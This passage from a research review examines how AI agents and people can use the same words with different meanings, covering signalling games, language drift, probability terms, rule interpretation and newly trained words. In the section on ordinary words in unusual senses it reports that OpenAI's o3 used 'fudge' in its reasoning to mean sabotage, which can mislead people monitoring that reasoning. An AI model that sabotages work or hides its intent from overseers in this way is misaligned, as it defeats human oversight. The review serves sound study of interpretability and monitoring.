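| Sends on seeing red | bo | ka |
| Sends on seeing green | ka | bo |
| On receiving "bo" | closes the switch | opens the switch |
| On receiving "ka" | opens the switch | closes the switch |

These two agents succeed in every round. When A sees red and sends "bo", B opens the switch, and when B sees red and sends "ka", A opens the switch. But A uses "bo" for red and B uses it for green. Kondylidis and colleagues call this a successful misunderstanding, because the agents earn the reward even though the receiver interprets the signal differently than the sender does.

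To detect such cases, the researchers used a measure called "intent met". After each round, they checked whether the sender would have taken the same action as the receiver if it had received its own signal. This round fails the check because A would have closed the switch on receiving "bo", while B opened it. The measure shows whether the two agents use the signal alike. Its name is a little misleading, because A has no information about what red requires and so cannot intend any particular action.

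The researchers ran the two-agent game 1,000 times, for 10,000 rounds each time. By the end, the average reward was 1.00, the highest possible, but the sender's intent was met in only 0.49 of rounds. About 40 per cent of the runs scored above 0.9 on this second measure, and another 40 per cent scored below 0.1. The agents had come to use the signals either in the same way or in exactly opposite ways, and the rewards did not show which.

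A successful misunderstanding can also lead to false beliefs about the world. If A assumes that B reads "bo" the same way, A will conclude that B closed the switch and that closing it is right for red. As long as A and B play only with each other, no reward will contradict these beliefs.

The problem appeared when a third agent joined. After another 10,000 rounds, the average reward was only 0.80, which corresponds to success in 90 per cent of rounds. Groups whose first two members used the signals in the same way recovered, but those that had relied on successful misunderstandings generally didn't. A newcomer to such a group receives "bo" from A for red and from B for green, and its totals don't record which agent sent each signal.

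The learning rule probably made recovery harder than it had to be. After 10,000 rounds, an agent would have had around 2,000 points for each of its usual signals, so changing its habits would have taken a great many failures. Meanwhile, A and B continued to succeed with each other, which added more points. Agents that gave more weight to recent rounds might have recovered.

Groups of three agents that all played with each other from the start did much better, with a reward of 0.99 and an intent-met score of 0.98. They later added a fourth agent without lasting trouble. When two of the three had not played with each other, the reward was still 0.99, but the intent-met score was only 0.50. Once those two played together, the group's reward fell and ended at 0.71.

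### Why a third partner makes a difference

Kondylidis and colleagues conclude from simulations that agents can be sure of sharing their interpretations only if the group has at least three members and every pair is in contact. The derivation below, which is this report's own, explains their results and shows that requiring contact between every pair is more than is needed.

Let f(x) be the right action in state x, with a different right action for each state. Agent i sends the signal s_i(x) in state x, and never uses one signal for two states. On receiving a signal c, it takes the action r_i(c). Agents i and j always succeed with each other if, for every state x,

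r_j(s_i(x)) = f(x) and r_i(s_j(x)) = f(x).

The first equation ties j's reading to i's sending, and the second ties i's reading to j's sending. Neither ties i's sending to j's, so s_i and s_j can differ. With two states and two signals, each agent has two ways of sending. If each agent settles on one independently, the two agents will match half the time.

Now suppose that i and j both succeed with a third agent, k. Then

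r_k(s_i(x)) = f(x) = r_k(s_j(x)).

If there are only as many signals as states, k must respond to each signal with a different action, so s_i(x) and s_j(x) must be the same signal. Any two agents who succeed with the same third agent therefore send the same signal in each state. If three agents all succeed with one another, this applies to every pair, so all three send the same signals. Each also reads its own signals correctly, because its partners send the same ones.

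The agents in the simulation ended up with about one signal per state, but part of the argument holds even if they have more. Agents i and j might then use different signals for the same state, much as some people say "sofa" and others say "couch". They still could not use the same signal for different states, because k would have to respond to it in two ways.

If i and j both deal with k but never with each other, they still have to send the same signal for each state, but k can use the signals the opposite way. If it does, i and j have identical vocabularies, but each reads the signals in the opposite way to how it sends them. With two states, they get every round wrong when they meet.

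The same can happen in a group of any size if it consists of two camps whose members deal only with the other camp. Suppose ten buyers deal only with ten suppliers. Members of each camp all send signals the same way because they have trading partners in common. Yet the two camps can use every signal in opposite ways while all their deals succeed, and adding more buyers or suppliers won't reveal the mismatch.

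We can compare these conclusions with the simulations. If one pair of three agents has never met, half of the groups should have no misunderstanding and earn a reward of 1 when everyone plays. In the other half, two pairs succeed and the third always fails, for an average of (1 + 1 − 1) ÷ 3 = 0.33. Over all groups, the reward should therefore be about 0.67. Similar calculations give the other expected values:

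| Measure | Expected from the derivation | Result in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Two agents: intent met | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Three mutual partners: intent met | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Three agents, one pair apart: agreement averaged over all pairs | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| The same three when all play together: reward | 0.67 | 0.69 at first, 0.71 at the end |
| Four agents in two camps: agreement averaged over all pairs | 0.67 | 0.64 |
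| The same four when all play together: reward | 0.67 | 0.68 at the end |

The fit is close, but agreement within each camp of the four-agent group averaged 0.86, compared with 1 in the derivation. Spare signals might explain the difference, since they would let two agents in the same camp use different signals for the same state.

The derivation also shows that not every pair needs to meet. Five agents in a ring, each dealing only with its two neighbours, would all send alike if every pair of neighbours succeeded with each other. Agents two places apart share a neighbour and so must send alike, and steps of two eventually reach all five. In a ring of four, steps of two only connect opposite agents, so the two opposite pairs could send differently.

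For larger populations, Kondylidis and colleagues suggest using a team of three agents to detect misunderstandings. The three would first certify their signals by making sure that they succeed with each other in every state. Any other agent that succeeded with one of them in every state would then share their interpretations too. This follows from the derivation, but only for the states that come up, so the test could still miss a difference like the one over the fragile substation.

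The test also relies on the third agent reading a signal the same way no matter who sends it. An interpreter who takes "Gift" to mean poison from a German speaker and a present from an English speaker will succeed with both, even though the two speakers mean different things by it. People often adjust to their partners, as did the speakers who settled on "the pennyloafer" for a shoe, so a colleague communicating well with two people is weaker evidence that those two understand each other.

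### What earlier studies had noticed

Graesser, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Emergent Linguistic Phenomena in Multi-Agent Communication Games*, found much the same effect in neural networks, although Kondylidis and colleagues later believed that they were the first to study consistent success with misaligned meanings. Each of two agents saw half of an image, and after exchanging messages, both had to choose the best of ten captions. The pair did well together, but when each agent played with a copy of itself, success fell to 10 per cent, the same as guessing. In groups of three or more, agents did as well with copies of themselves as with others.

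This suggests that successful misunderstandings do not require entirely separate environments, since both halves came from the same picture. *Miss Tools and Mr Fruit* (2019) reports that even agents with perfectly symmetric roles developed distinct personal codes. Kondylidis and colleagues' main additions were measuring the misunderstandings directly and varying which agents could meet.

Other researchers had asked whether the agents were communicating at all. In *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019) distinguished "positive signalling", in which an agent's messages are related to what it sees or does, from "positive listening", in which messages affect what another agent does. Most measures then in use detected only positive signalling.

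Researchers trained pairs of agents on games in which each agent's reward depended on both agents' actions. The agents could see the possible rewards, which changed randomly every round, and could exchange messages before acting. One agent's messages came to predict its next action, as a useful announcement of its plans would, but this happened even when the other agent couldn't receive them. When the researchers replaced every message with a random one before it arrived, the original messages still predicted the sender's actions about as well. In the smallest game, the measure of this relationship was 0.202 normally and 0.198 with scrambled messages.

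The cause was that the same layers of each agent's network produced both its action and its message, so information about the action leaked into the message whether or not the listener used it. When each agent had separate networks for actions and messages, the measure fell to 0.028. The listeners had little reason to use the messages, because they could predict the other agent's action about as well from the rewards on offer.

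Lowe and colleagues recommended testing whether a different message would change the listener's action. Changing the message made practically no difference in 89 per cent of cases in the smallest game and 99.9 per cent in the largest. This test detects messages that the listener ignores, but it would miss a successful misunderstanding. If we replace A's "bo" with "ka", B closes the switch instead of opening it, so the message clearly affects B's action. To find out that A and B use the signals in opposite ways, we also have to check what A would do if it received the same signal.

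### Familiar words under a reward

Agents that start with a human language can also develop their own meanings for its words. If training rewards only the result, they can change how they use English words as long as they still succeed, which researchers call language drift. *Interactive Reinforcement Learning for Object Grounding via Self-Talking* (2017) reported this problem early on, in conversations about objects in images. Training raised the success rate but caused drift, and the researchers concluded that such tasks need a measure of meaning as well as success.

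In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) treated translation as a game between agents and tried two ways to limit drift. One rewarded sentences to which a language model assigned high probability, and the other tied the sentences to images. Combining the two worked best. This makes sense because a fluency check alone doesn't measure whether the words still have the right meaning. "The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" are equally good English, but only the first matches a picture of a dog chasing a cat.

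More recent work has found drift in reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, studied training that rewards a model only if its final answer is correct. In one of their examples, a small model solving a maths problem confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. The model still used ordinary English words but had changed what they referred to.

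They define language drift as the average distance between the model's output and what people would write:

drift = average over questions x of D_KL(P(reasoning, answer | x) ‖ π(reasoning, answer | x))

Here P is the probability that a person would write a given chain of reasoning and answer, and π is the probability that the model would. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which grows when the model gives a very low probability to something people do write. Sullivan and Koller prove that training on correct answers sets no upper limit on this divergence, because the reasoning can change in any way that doesn't reduce the reward. Training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does set a limit, because the model has to stay close to them.

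The experiments suggest that drift occurs mainly when a model has to learn something new, and less when training only brings out abilities it already has. Separate training runs also drifted in different ways, even when they started from the same model and used the same data. Two copies of a model could therefore learn to solve a problem while becoming harder for each other to read.

Sullivan and Koller also prove that limiting drift limits the reward a model can earn. This doesn't show that better models must use words in stranger ways, because their definition of drift counts more than changes in language. Suppose that people give a certain wrong answer 10 per cent of the time. If a model gives it with a probability of 0.001, this adds 0.1 × ln(0.1 ÷ 0.001) ≈ 0.46 to the sum behind the drift score. If the model improves and the probability falls to one in a million, it adds about 1.15,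 even if the model writes clear English throughout. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in this proof can come entirely from the answers. They argue that a model that gave right answers after typically wrong human reasoning must be interpreting that reasoning differently. However, a model could instead write correct reasoning in ordinary words.

### From two signals to a working vocabulary

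The agents in the switch game had only two signals, no earlier language and no way to ask a question. Teams of people or language models have more signals, an existing language and ways to ask questions, which changes how likely successful misunderstandings are.

With only two signals, two agents either agree completely or misunderstand each other completely, and they agree by chance half the time. If two agents independently settle on one signal for each of n states, they will match on one state in n on average. *Shaping Shared Languages* (2025) describes a game in which people and language models learned invented words such as "watopo" for combinations of three shapes, three colours and three amounts. Two independent codes for these 27 combinations would match on an average of only one. Larger vocabularies therefore make chance agreement rarer, but they also allow partial misunderstandings,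 in which most words match and a few don't. Kondylidis and colleagues repeated their experiments with three states and three actions and say that the same two conditions held, but they give no figures.

Shared experience makes agreement much easier. In *Lexical Consensus* (Vera, 2026), agents learned nonsense words from Lewis Carroll, such as "slithy" and "vorpal", as names for kinds of image. The experimenter taught every agent the same names, using different examples for each, and all the agents processed the images with the same fixed vision network. Even without feedback from each other, they all agreed on 93 per cent of images. Feedback raised this to 98 per cent.

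But feedback hardly changed the agents' representations. Vera measured the distance between different agents' internal summaries of the same word, and it shrank by only about 0.0015. In a further test, random feedback brought the agents' representations closer together than meaningful feedback did. Agents can therefore learn to use words slightly more alike without representing them more alike. Vera acknowledges, however, that the agents agreed so well at the start that feedback had little left to improve. The experiment doesn't show what feedback would do for agents that see the world differently.

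It does show that what agents can see affects which words they can learn. After five examples, agents named images correctly 94 per cent of the time when each word stood for one natural category, but only 53 per cent of the time when a word covered two categories that looked very different. Guessing would be right 33 per cent of the time. Two agents with different vision systems might therefore learn different versions of the same word, since images that look similar to one may not look similar to the other.

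Agents can also overcome differences in language if they know enough about the task. Goldman, Allen and Zilberstein (2006), in *Learning to Communicate in a Decentralized Environment*, cited the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter as an example of why machines need to learn what others mean. Each of their agents started with its own language and estimated how likely each message it received was to match each of its own, updating these estimates as it acted. Unlike the agents in the switch game, these agents already knew how to act in each situation and only had to learn to interpret messages, so they could check a translation against what they knew.

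People and language models have learned most of their words from many sources, which makes it less likely that two of them will use a common word in exactly opposite ways. The danger is greater for terms that a pair invents for its own work. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) showed that language models readily invent such terms under pressure to be brief. One agent described the symptoms of an ailing alien, and another had the instructions for treating it. With a limit of 2,000 characters per round, the agents kept writing in English. With a limit of 150, the stronger models developed codes that people couldn't understand, but only if they could also discuss their terms between rounds without that limit.

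The researchers then replaced one agent with a newcomer that had seen the code in use but not the discussions that defined it. Newcomers could learn the code from these examples, even if they were models too weak to invent one. They also asked what particular terms meant, especially when they couldn't work out the meaning from a term's parts, and asked less often when they had seen more examples.

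A question like this could end the misunderstanding in the switch game if it were about when B uses the signal. B could truthfully answer yes to "Did you understand 'bo'?" without revealing the difference. But if A asked, "When would you say 'bo'?", B would answer, "When I see green," and A would know that they used the signal differently. To have this conversation, A and B would need another language in which "green" meant the same to both.

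## Tests of what ordinary words mean to language models

Language models and people share a language, so a researcher can ask a model what it means by a word and compare the answer with a person's. The answer is reliable only if the model also uses the word that way. Researchers have studied this with words for probability, technical terms, written rules and newly invented words.

### The number behind "likely"

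In 1951, American intelligence officials wrote in an estimate that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of those officials, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a reader at the State Department asked him what odds they had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which surprised the reader, who had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the phrase with him what they had meant, and found that their answers ranged from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent.

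*Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability* (2022) reproduces figures from a survey by Fagen-Ulmschneider (2015). The median answer was 70 per cent for "likely" and 20 per cent for "unlikely", with a spread of 15 points around "unlikely". If that spread is a standard deviation and the answers were roughly bell-shaped, two randomly chosen people's answers for "unlikely" would differ by about 17 points on average.

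In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 language models, ten times each, to give a whole number between 0 and 100 for each of 11 expressions, from "impossible" to "certain". They compared the averages with those that Mosteller and Youtz had compiled from 20 studies of people. On average, the models put the expressions in the same order as people did and agreed closely with them on "impossible", "even chance" and "certain". They differed most on "possible", which averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The human average is misleading, though, because people tend to put "possible" either near zero or near 50.

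The models' other numbers also tended to be higher than people's. Adding the numbers for opposite words gives an idea of how much higher. For instance, if "likely" meant 80 and "unlikely" meant 20, the sum would be 100.

| Pair of opposites | Sum for people | Sum for models | Models' average excess per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| impossible + certain | 98 | 99.9 | 1.0 |
| very unlikely + very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 1.4 |
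| improbable + probable | 84 | 91.3 | 3.6 |
| unlikely + likely | 85 | 95.7 | 5.4 |

These differences are much smaller than the 17-point difference between two people, so the average model is closer to the average person than people are to each other. Petridis and colleagues suspected that models overrate negative words such as "unlikely" more than positive ones. The evidence is weak, since the extra difference was only about 2.1 points and at the edge of statistical significance.

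A small difference can still matter if it is always in the same direction. When a medical assistant program calls a side effect "unlikely", a patient will tend to assume a lower risk than the probability the program assigns to that word. But this follows only if the word stands for the same probability when the program writes it as when it reads it.

The researchers tested this with a round trip. They gave each model a number, asked for a word or short phrase that described it, and then asked in a separate query what number the word stood for. If a model turns 30 into "unlikely" and "unlikely" into 20, the error is 10 points. Some error is unavoidable, because a model that uses only a few words cannot distinguish every number. The average error was 4.5 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.5. Four smaller models had average errors above 25 points, which is what a model would get by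 answering 50 every time, and the results for one of them, Mistral-7B, were statistically indistinguishable from chance. If such a model gives a sensible number for "unlikely", that is weak evidence of when it would choose the word.

To test whether people and models use a word like "unlikely" the same way, researchers would have to check whether they apply it to the same events. Translating between words and numbers doesn't quite test this. Petridis and colleagues describe a study by Belem and colleagues that came closer, because it attached such expressions to statements. Models gave the same expression a higher number when they treated the statement as true than when they treated it as false. People did this too, but much less.

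The wording of the prompt could explain some of the results. Petridis and colleagues used a single template, in which they described 50 as a coin flip, and this may have drawn the answers for "possible" towards 50. When they also asked for an explanation, most models became more consistent with themselves but differed more from each other. Some models misunderstood the task, so their answers are little evidence of what the words mean to them. GPT-5.4-nano once estimated a 90 per cent chance for "impossible", and gpt-oss-20b discussed how likely anybody was to type the prompt.

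### Defining a word and applying it

Teachers often ask students for a definition to find out whether they understand a concept. This works because people misunderstand concepts in fairly predictable ways. Someone who believes the middle line of a haiku has eight syllables instead of seven will get both the definition and the poems wrong. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue that models can fail in less predictable ways, so a good definition from a model is weaker evidence of understanding than one from a person.

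They treat an interpretation of a concept as a function f that labels every relevant piece of text, such as a definition or an example, as valid or invalid. The correct interpretation is f*. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, S, that no person could get right without understanding the concept:

if f is a possible human interpretation and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*.

A model has Potemkin understanding of a concept if it answers every question in a test set correctly but still interprets the concept incorrectly. The name comes from Potemkin villages, façades built to look like real settlements.

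The researchers asked seven models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. The models got 94.2 per cent of the definitions right. The researchers then counted how often a model failed to use a concept it had defined correctly.

| Task | Reported failure rate | Range across models | Share of answers that were wrong |
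|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether an example fits the concept | 0.55 | 0.47–0.66 | 27.5% |
| Write an example that meets certain conditions | 0.40 | 0.23–0.62 | 40% |
| Edit an example so that it does or does not fit | 0.40 | 0.29–0.52 | 40% |

The first rate is twice the share of examples that the models misjudged, which was about a quarter. Guessing would be right half the time on that task, so the researchers doubled the error rate to make 1 mean no better than guessing. The models therefore show strong agreement in how they define terms but much weaker agreement in how they use them. In one case, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then completed a poem with a word that did not rhyme, and afterwards recognised the mistake.

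People also define some things better than they apply them. Plenty of readers could describe a Shakespearean sonnet but would struggle to write one. Mancoridis and colleagues reply that people who understood the concepts would not make the models' mistakes, and they give examples. Error rates for people who had defined the same concepts correctly would be better evidence. They would be especially useful for the psychology questions, in which models judged whether posts from a Reddit forum showed a particular bias, because the correct answers came from behavioural scientists and experts can disagree about such cases.

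A single definition may also be too easy to count as a keystone. The researchers simulated stricter keystones by requiring a model to also classify several examples correctly, and found that this improved its later performance only modestly. But they counted a concept as understood only if the model then correctly answered all of ten further questions. Someone who gets 95 per cent of such questions right would pass only about 60 per cent of the time (0.95¹⁰). This measure can therefore make occasional mistakes look like a lack of understanding.

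A model that misuses a concept may have a consistent but wrong idea of it, or it may give conflicting answers. To find out which, the researchers asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate query whether the text was an example. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet contradicted themselves in nearly a third of cases, compared with about 2 per cent for the reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1.

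In another test, models wrote new questions related to ones they had already got right, answered them and then graded their own answers. On a scale where 1 again means no better than guessing, o3-mini scored 0.66 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.36. o3-mini had contradicted itself far less than Claude in the first test but did so more in this one, so the two tests probably do not measure the same kind of confusion. The researchers call the average of 0.62 a lower bound on Potemkin understanding because they count every conflict as a misunderstanding, but a careless slip would also produce a conflict. They also conclude that models contain conflicting representations of the same idea, which goes beyond their evidence because they compared only the models' answers.

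The prompts may explain part of the gap between how well models define concepts and how well they apply them. The classification prompt asked whether an example was a true instance of a concept. Models might have done better if they had first had to write out their definition and check the example against it. That would mean they knew the rule but didn't use it unprompted, which is a different problem from not knowing it.

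Nobody appears to have published a retest on newer models, so these rates may not hold for current ones. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026), which reports a related test, suggests that models still have trouble with definitions. Six models judged whether definitions of technical terms were correct, and were much better at detecting mistakes than at accepting correct definitions. The researchers think that the models learned superficial links between terms. However, a model that rejects too many definitions will catch most of the mistakes even if it understands none of the definitions, and asking a model to check a definition may encourage it to reject the definition by suggesting that something is wrong.

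Asking a model to define a term is therefore a poor test of whether a team can rely on how the model uses it. The communications agent in the substation story might have defined "stable" as an engineer would and still told residents to switch everything on. A better test would be to ask about a substation that is within its limits but cannot take a full load.

### Different readings of the same rules

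Companies write rules for how their language models should behave and train the models to follow them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), including researchers from Anthropic, looked for situations that such rules fail to settle. They paired values from a list of 3,307 that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, for example business optimisation with doing exactly as the user asks. Language models then wrote requests that forced a choice between the two values. One request was for a paragraph telling a company's board, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud would definitely save 50 per cent of its IT costs.

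The researchers gave more than 300,000 of these scenarios to 12 models, and the models' responses diverged substantially in over 70,000 of them. The models came from four companies and had different training, so the divergence doesn't show that they read any rule differently. A smaller test gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the same rules. Each received OpenAI's full Model Spec, the company's published rules for its models, and judged whether 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied with it.

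Any two of these judges agreed on 72.3 per cent of responses on average. Some of that agreement would happen by chance. The judges flagged about 40 per cent of responses as problematic overall, so if they had done this at random, two of them would have agreed on 0.4² + 0.6², or 52 per cent. Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.723 − 0.52) ÷ (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

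A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. Zhang and colleagues describe 0.42 as moderate.

The judges might simply have differed in strictness, since Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48.1 per cent of responses, compared with 35.5 per cent for o3 and 36.5 per cent for Gemini. If that were the only difference, the stricter judge in each pair would flag everything that the other did and a few more. The share on which they disagreed would then equal the difference between their flagging rates. It was much larger:

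| Judges | Difference in share flagged | Responses on which they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 12.6 points | 32.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.6 points | 27.6% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0 point | 23.2% |

Some disagreements were about what a word in the rules covers. One user asked for a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change. The resulting outline contained no false statements, and the judge o3 accepted it. Claude 4 Sonnet rejected it because it treated the omission of well-established theories as a breach of the rules' call for factual accuracy. Another user asked how a bank assesses loans and received a simplified educational example. o3 treated this as financial advice that needed a disclaimer, while Claude 4 Sonnet did not.

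Other disagreements were about which rule should take priority. In one case, a user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini approved of the refusal because the rules allow a model to push back politely when a request goes against the user's interests. Claude 4 Sonnet objected because the rules also let users have their own material transformed. The two judges might have agreed on what each rule meant and still disagreed about the refusal.

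All three judges had the same text but sometimes applied it differently. They also had the same prompt, so a difference in prompts cannot explain why their verdicts differed. Random variation might explain some of the disagreement, because a model may give different verdicts on the same response. Zhang and colleagues say they verified that most disagreements came from different interpretations rather than oversights. They add that people could also interpret the rules differently, in which case the disagreements may be due more to vague rules than to how models read them. Asking several people to judge the same responses would help to separate these two explanations. The scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the judges would probably agree more often on ordinary requests.

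### Ordinary words in unusual senses

People or other programs can read a reasoning model's written reasoning to see what it is about to do, but they can be misled if the model uses ordinary words in its own way. *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication* (Schoenegger, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports, citing Schoen and colleagues (2025), that OpenAI's o3 consistently used terms like "fudge" in its reasoning to mean sabotage. In everyday English, to fudge a figure or an answer is to be vague or slightly dishonest about it. A reader who took the word that way would realise that something was wrong but might badly underestimate it, and would be less likely to notice the odd usage than if the model had used a nonsense word.

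To show that a word has a settled private sense, researchers would need to collect many uses, not just a few striking examples, and check whether the unusual reading predicts the model's next action better than the ordinary one does. They would also need to check the prompt, because the model may be repeating a term from its instructions.

Studies of other models have also found strange reasoning text, but most of it is hard to read rather than deceptively familiar. Sullivan and Koller recount that DeepSeek-R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese. Jose (2025) found apparently meaningless passages in the reasoning of several leading models. Removing them made the models perform considerably worse, so they seem to have had some use. Users have also complained about the private-sounding style of Anthropic's Claude models, and somebody has built a translator that turns "Merge is owner-gated; only owners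 can land" into "Only owners can merge". Programmers already use "land" to mean "merge", so that example is less private than it looks.

Sullivan and Koller tested how easily other language models could follow the reasoning of three small models on school maths problems. They cut each piece of reasoning off at ten points, hid the original question and had the other models guess the final answer. For Llama and Gemma, the answer was harder to guess after training that rewarded correct answers than after training on worked examples. For Qwen, which could already solve many of the problems before training, there was hardly any difference. With only three models, something other than Qwen's earlier ability could explain why its result differed.

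This test measures whether a reader reaches the same answer. Doing so may depend more on the numbers in the text than on the meaning of any word, so a reader could guess every answer correctly and still misunderstand "fudge".

### New words for machine concepts

If a model's concepts differ from ours, calling them by our words may hide the difference. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people should coin new words for such concepts. They give the example of a unit in a neural network that became known as the "sentiment neuron" because its activity matched the tone of reviews fairly well. The label makes it easy to assume the unit responds to everything people call sentiment, whereas an unfamiliar word would remind researchers to check.

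Some machine concepts may have no human word. Schut and colleagues found concepts in the chess program AlphaZero that were new to people and taught them to four leading grandmasters. A new word for such a concept would let players mention it without explaining it each time and combine it with words they already know.

Their method teaches a model a new word by example:

1. Add a word, w, to the model's vocabulary. Like every other word, it needs an embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the model.
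2. Use w in ordinary requests, such as "Give me a w answer".
3. Pair each request with a preferred response and a rejected one.
4. Adjust the embedding of w, and nothing else, until the model favours the preferred responses.

Training adjusts the embedding E_w to minimise the average of L(x, y_c, y_r), where x is the request, y_c is the preferred response, y_r is the rejected response, and L is a penalty for favouring the rejected response. The rest of the model stays frozen, so it behaves exactly as before when the word doesn't appear.

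Three small experiments tested this with Google's Gemma model. In one, prompts asked for responses of a certain length, up to 1,000 words. Gemma never complied when the prompt used the word "ensure", but did so much more often when a trained word replaced it. In another, Gemma had to guess a number from 1 to 9, and a new word made its guesses more varied. Without the word it nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses had only about a 20 per cent chance of including a randomly chosen target.

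The remaining experiment was an attempt to capture a concept of the model's own. Gemma scored its own responses, and a new word was trained on those it scored highest and lowest. When the new word replaced "good" in requests for extremely "good" responses, Gemma gave the results an average score of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 for extremely "not good" ones. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "not good" in this sense, Gemma refused and warned of hazardous ingredients. The refusal may reflect its standards, since refusals were often among the responses it scored lowest.

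In a follow-up, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, trained new words for seven simple concepts and then asked the model what each word meant. To check its explanations, they put them into the request in place of the new word and measured whether the responses changed in the same way. They scored each as a share of the gap between the model's normal behaviour and the training examples:

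| Concept | New word | Model's long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single-sentence answers | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average of all seven concepts | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions often worked nearly as well as the words, although nobody had trained the model to describe those words. The descriptions failed most clearly for the frequent use of "like", so a model can respond to a word correctly without being able to explain it well.

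The model surprised the researchers by suggesting "lack" as a synonym for the new word that produced single-sentence answers. When they asked Gemma for "a lack answer", its responses fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never seen the new word, went from a median of 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that means brevity to models but not to people. But a person asked for "a lack answer" might also guess that it should be brief, so the claim needs a comparison with people, and with other odd words to show that "lack" has a special effect.

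These experiments measure a form of agreement in use, because the model responds to a word as its trainers intended. The wording of the request also matters. The researchers trained the words in a single sentence pattern and found that the words combined better with each other after training on more patterns.

Critics can reply that existing words can describe any concept at greater length. In their original paper, Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but compare it to describing a house every time we want to mention one. That makes new words convenient rather than necessary. The follow-up results give the critics some support, since ordinary English descriptions closed 83 per cent of the gap on average, against 92 per cent for the new words. Most of the concepts were also human ones, since the researchers had produced the training examples by asking a model in English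 for short answers or flattery. The success of these words therefore does not show that machines have concepts that English cannot express. The word for Gemma's own idea of a good response is a better test of that claim, but its effect was small.

Another objection is that the gap will close by itself as larger models learn more about how people think. Hewitt and colleagues reply that models which surpass people will develop concepts that people lack, as AlphaZero seems to have done. Their reply is plausible for chess strategy, but it doesn't show that such models will differ more from people in how they use everyday words. Measurements of models' internal representations can test part of this disagreement.

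Later evidence also casts doubt on how far a model can explain a new word. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports tests of a trained word associated with reckless advice. A Qwen model suggested synonyms for the word, but these did not reproduce its effect. When the researchers typed them in, the model's answers were less dangerous than those of the untrained model. In one test of another model, OLMo, words that the researchers derived from its internal scores partly brought the behaviour back.

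New words also have drawbacks. *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering* (2025) cites a study by Zheng and colleagues (2024), in which replacing a single word with a recently coined near-synonym nearly halved the quality of machine translation on average. Training can teach one model a new word, but other models and people still have to learn it. Someone who infers Gemma's own sense of "good" from ten responses that fit it may still misjudge another response.

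## Language models working with people and with each other

People who work with a language model rarely ask it to define its terms. They give it a job, so any difference in meaning can only show up in the conversation or the result. The same is true when two models work together. Researchers have recorded many failures in such work, but agents can fail for other reasons, such as forgetting, planning badly or putting their own interests first. A failed task is therefore weak evidence of a difference in meaning until somebody has looked at what went wrong.

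### How often models check

In 2024, Shaikh and colleagues found that language models rarely asked for clarification or confirmed that they had understood. Their follow-up paper, *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025), studied logs of real conversations and labelled each turn by what it does for mutual understanding. Some labels, such as acknowledging an answer or following it up, mark a conversation that is moving forward. Others, such as asking for clarification, repairing a mistake or reformulating a request, mark possible trouble.

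A language model, GPT-4o mini, applied the labels, so any rate depends on how well it recognises each act. The researchers tested it on 30 conversations that contained 108 labelled acts, and it had an average F1 score of 0.75. This score combines precision, the share of its labels that were right, with recall, the share of the real cases that it found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

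It scored 0.67 for clarification, on only seven examples. It would get that score if it found five of the seven and wrongly labeled three other turns as clarification. This is accurate enough to detect a large difference between people and models, but not accurate enough to rank two models that ask for clarification almost equally often.

The researchers also built a benchmark of 1,740 tasks, divided almost evenly into four categories: advancing, addressing, disambiguating and no grounding. The 432 "no grounding" tasks are a useful control, since without them a model might do well by always asking a question.

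A benchmark like this can test whether a model reacts to a request that looks unclear. Hidden divergence is harder to test for because the request looks clear to both sides. The newcomers in the *GlossoGen* experiments asked what their partners' invented terms meant, but those terms were obviously strange, unlike a familiar word such as "stable". If a model doesn't ask for clarification, people may not catch the misunderstanding either, since they seem to start fewer repairs when they know they are talking to a machine.

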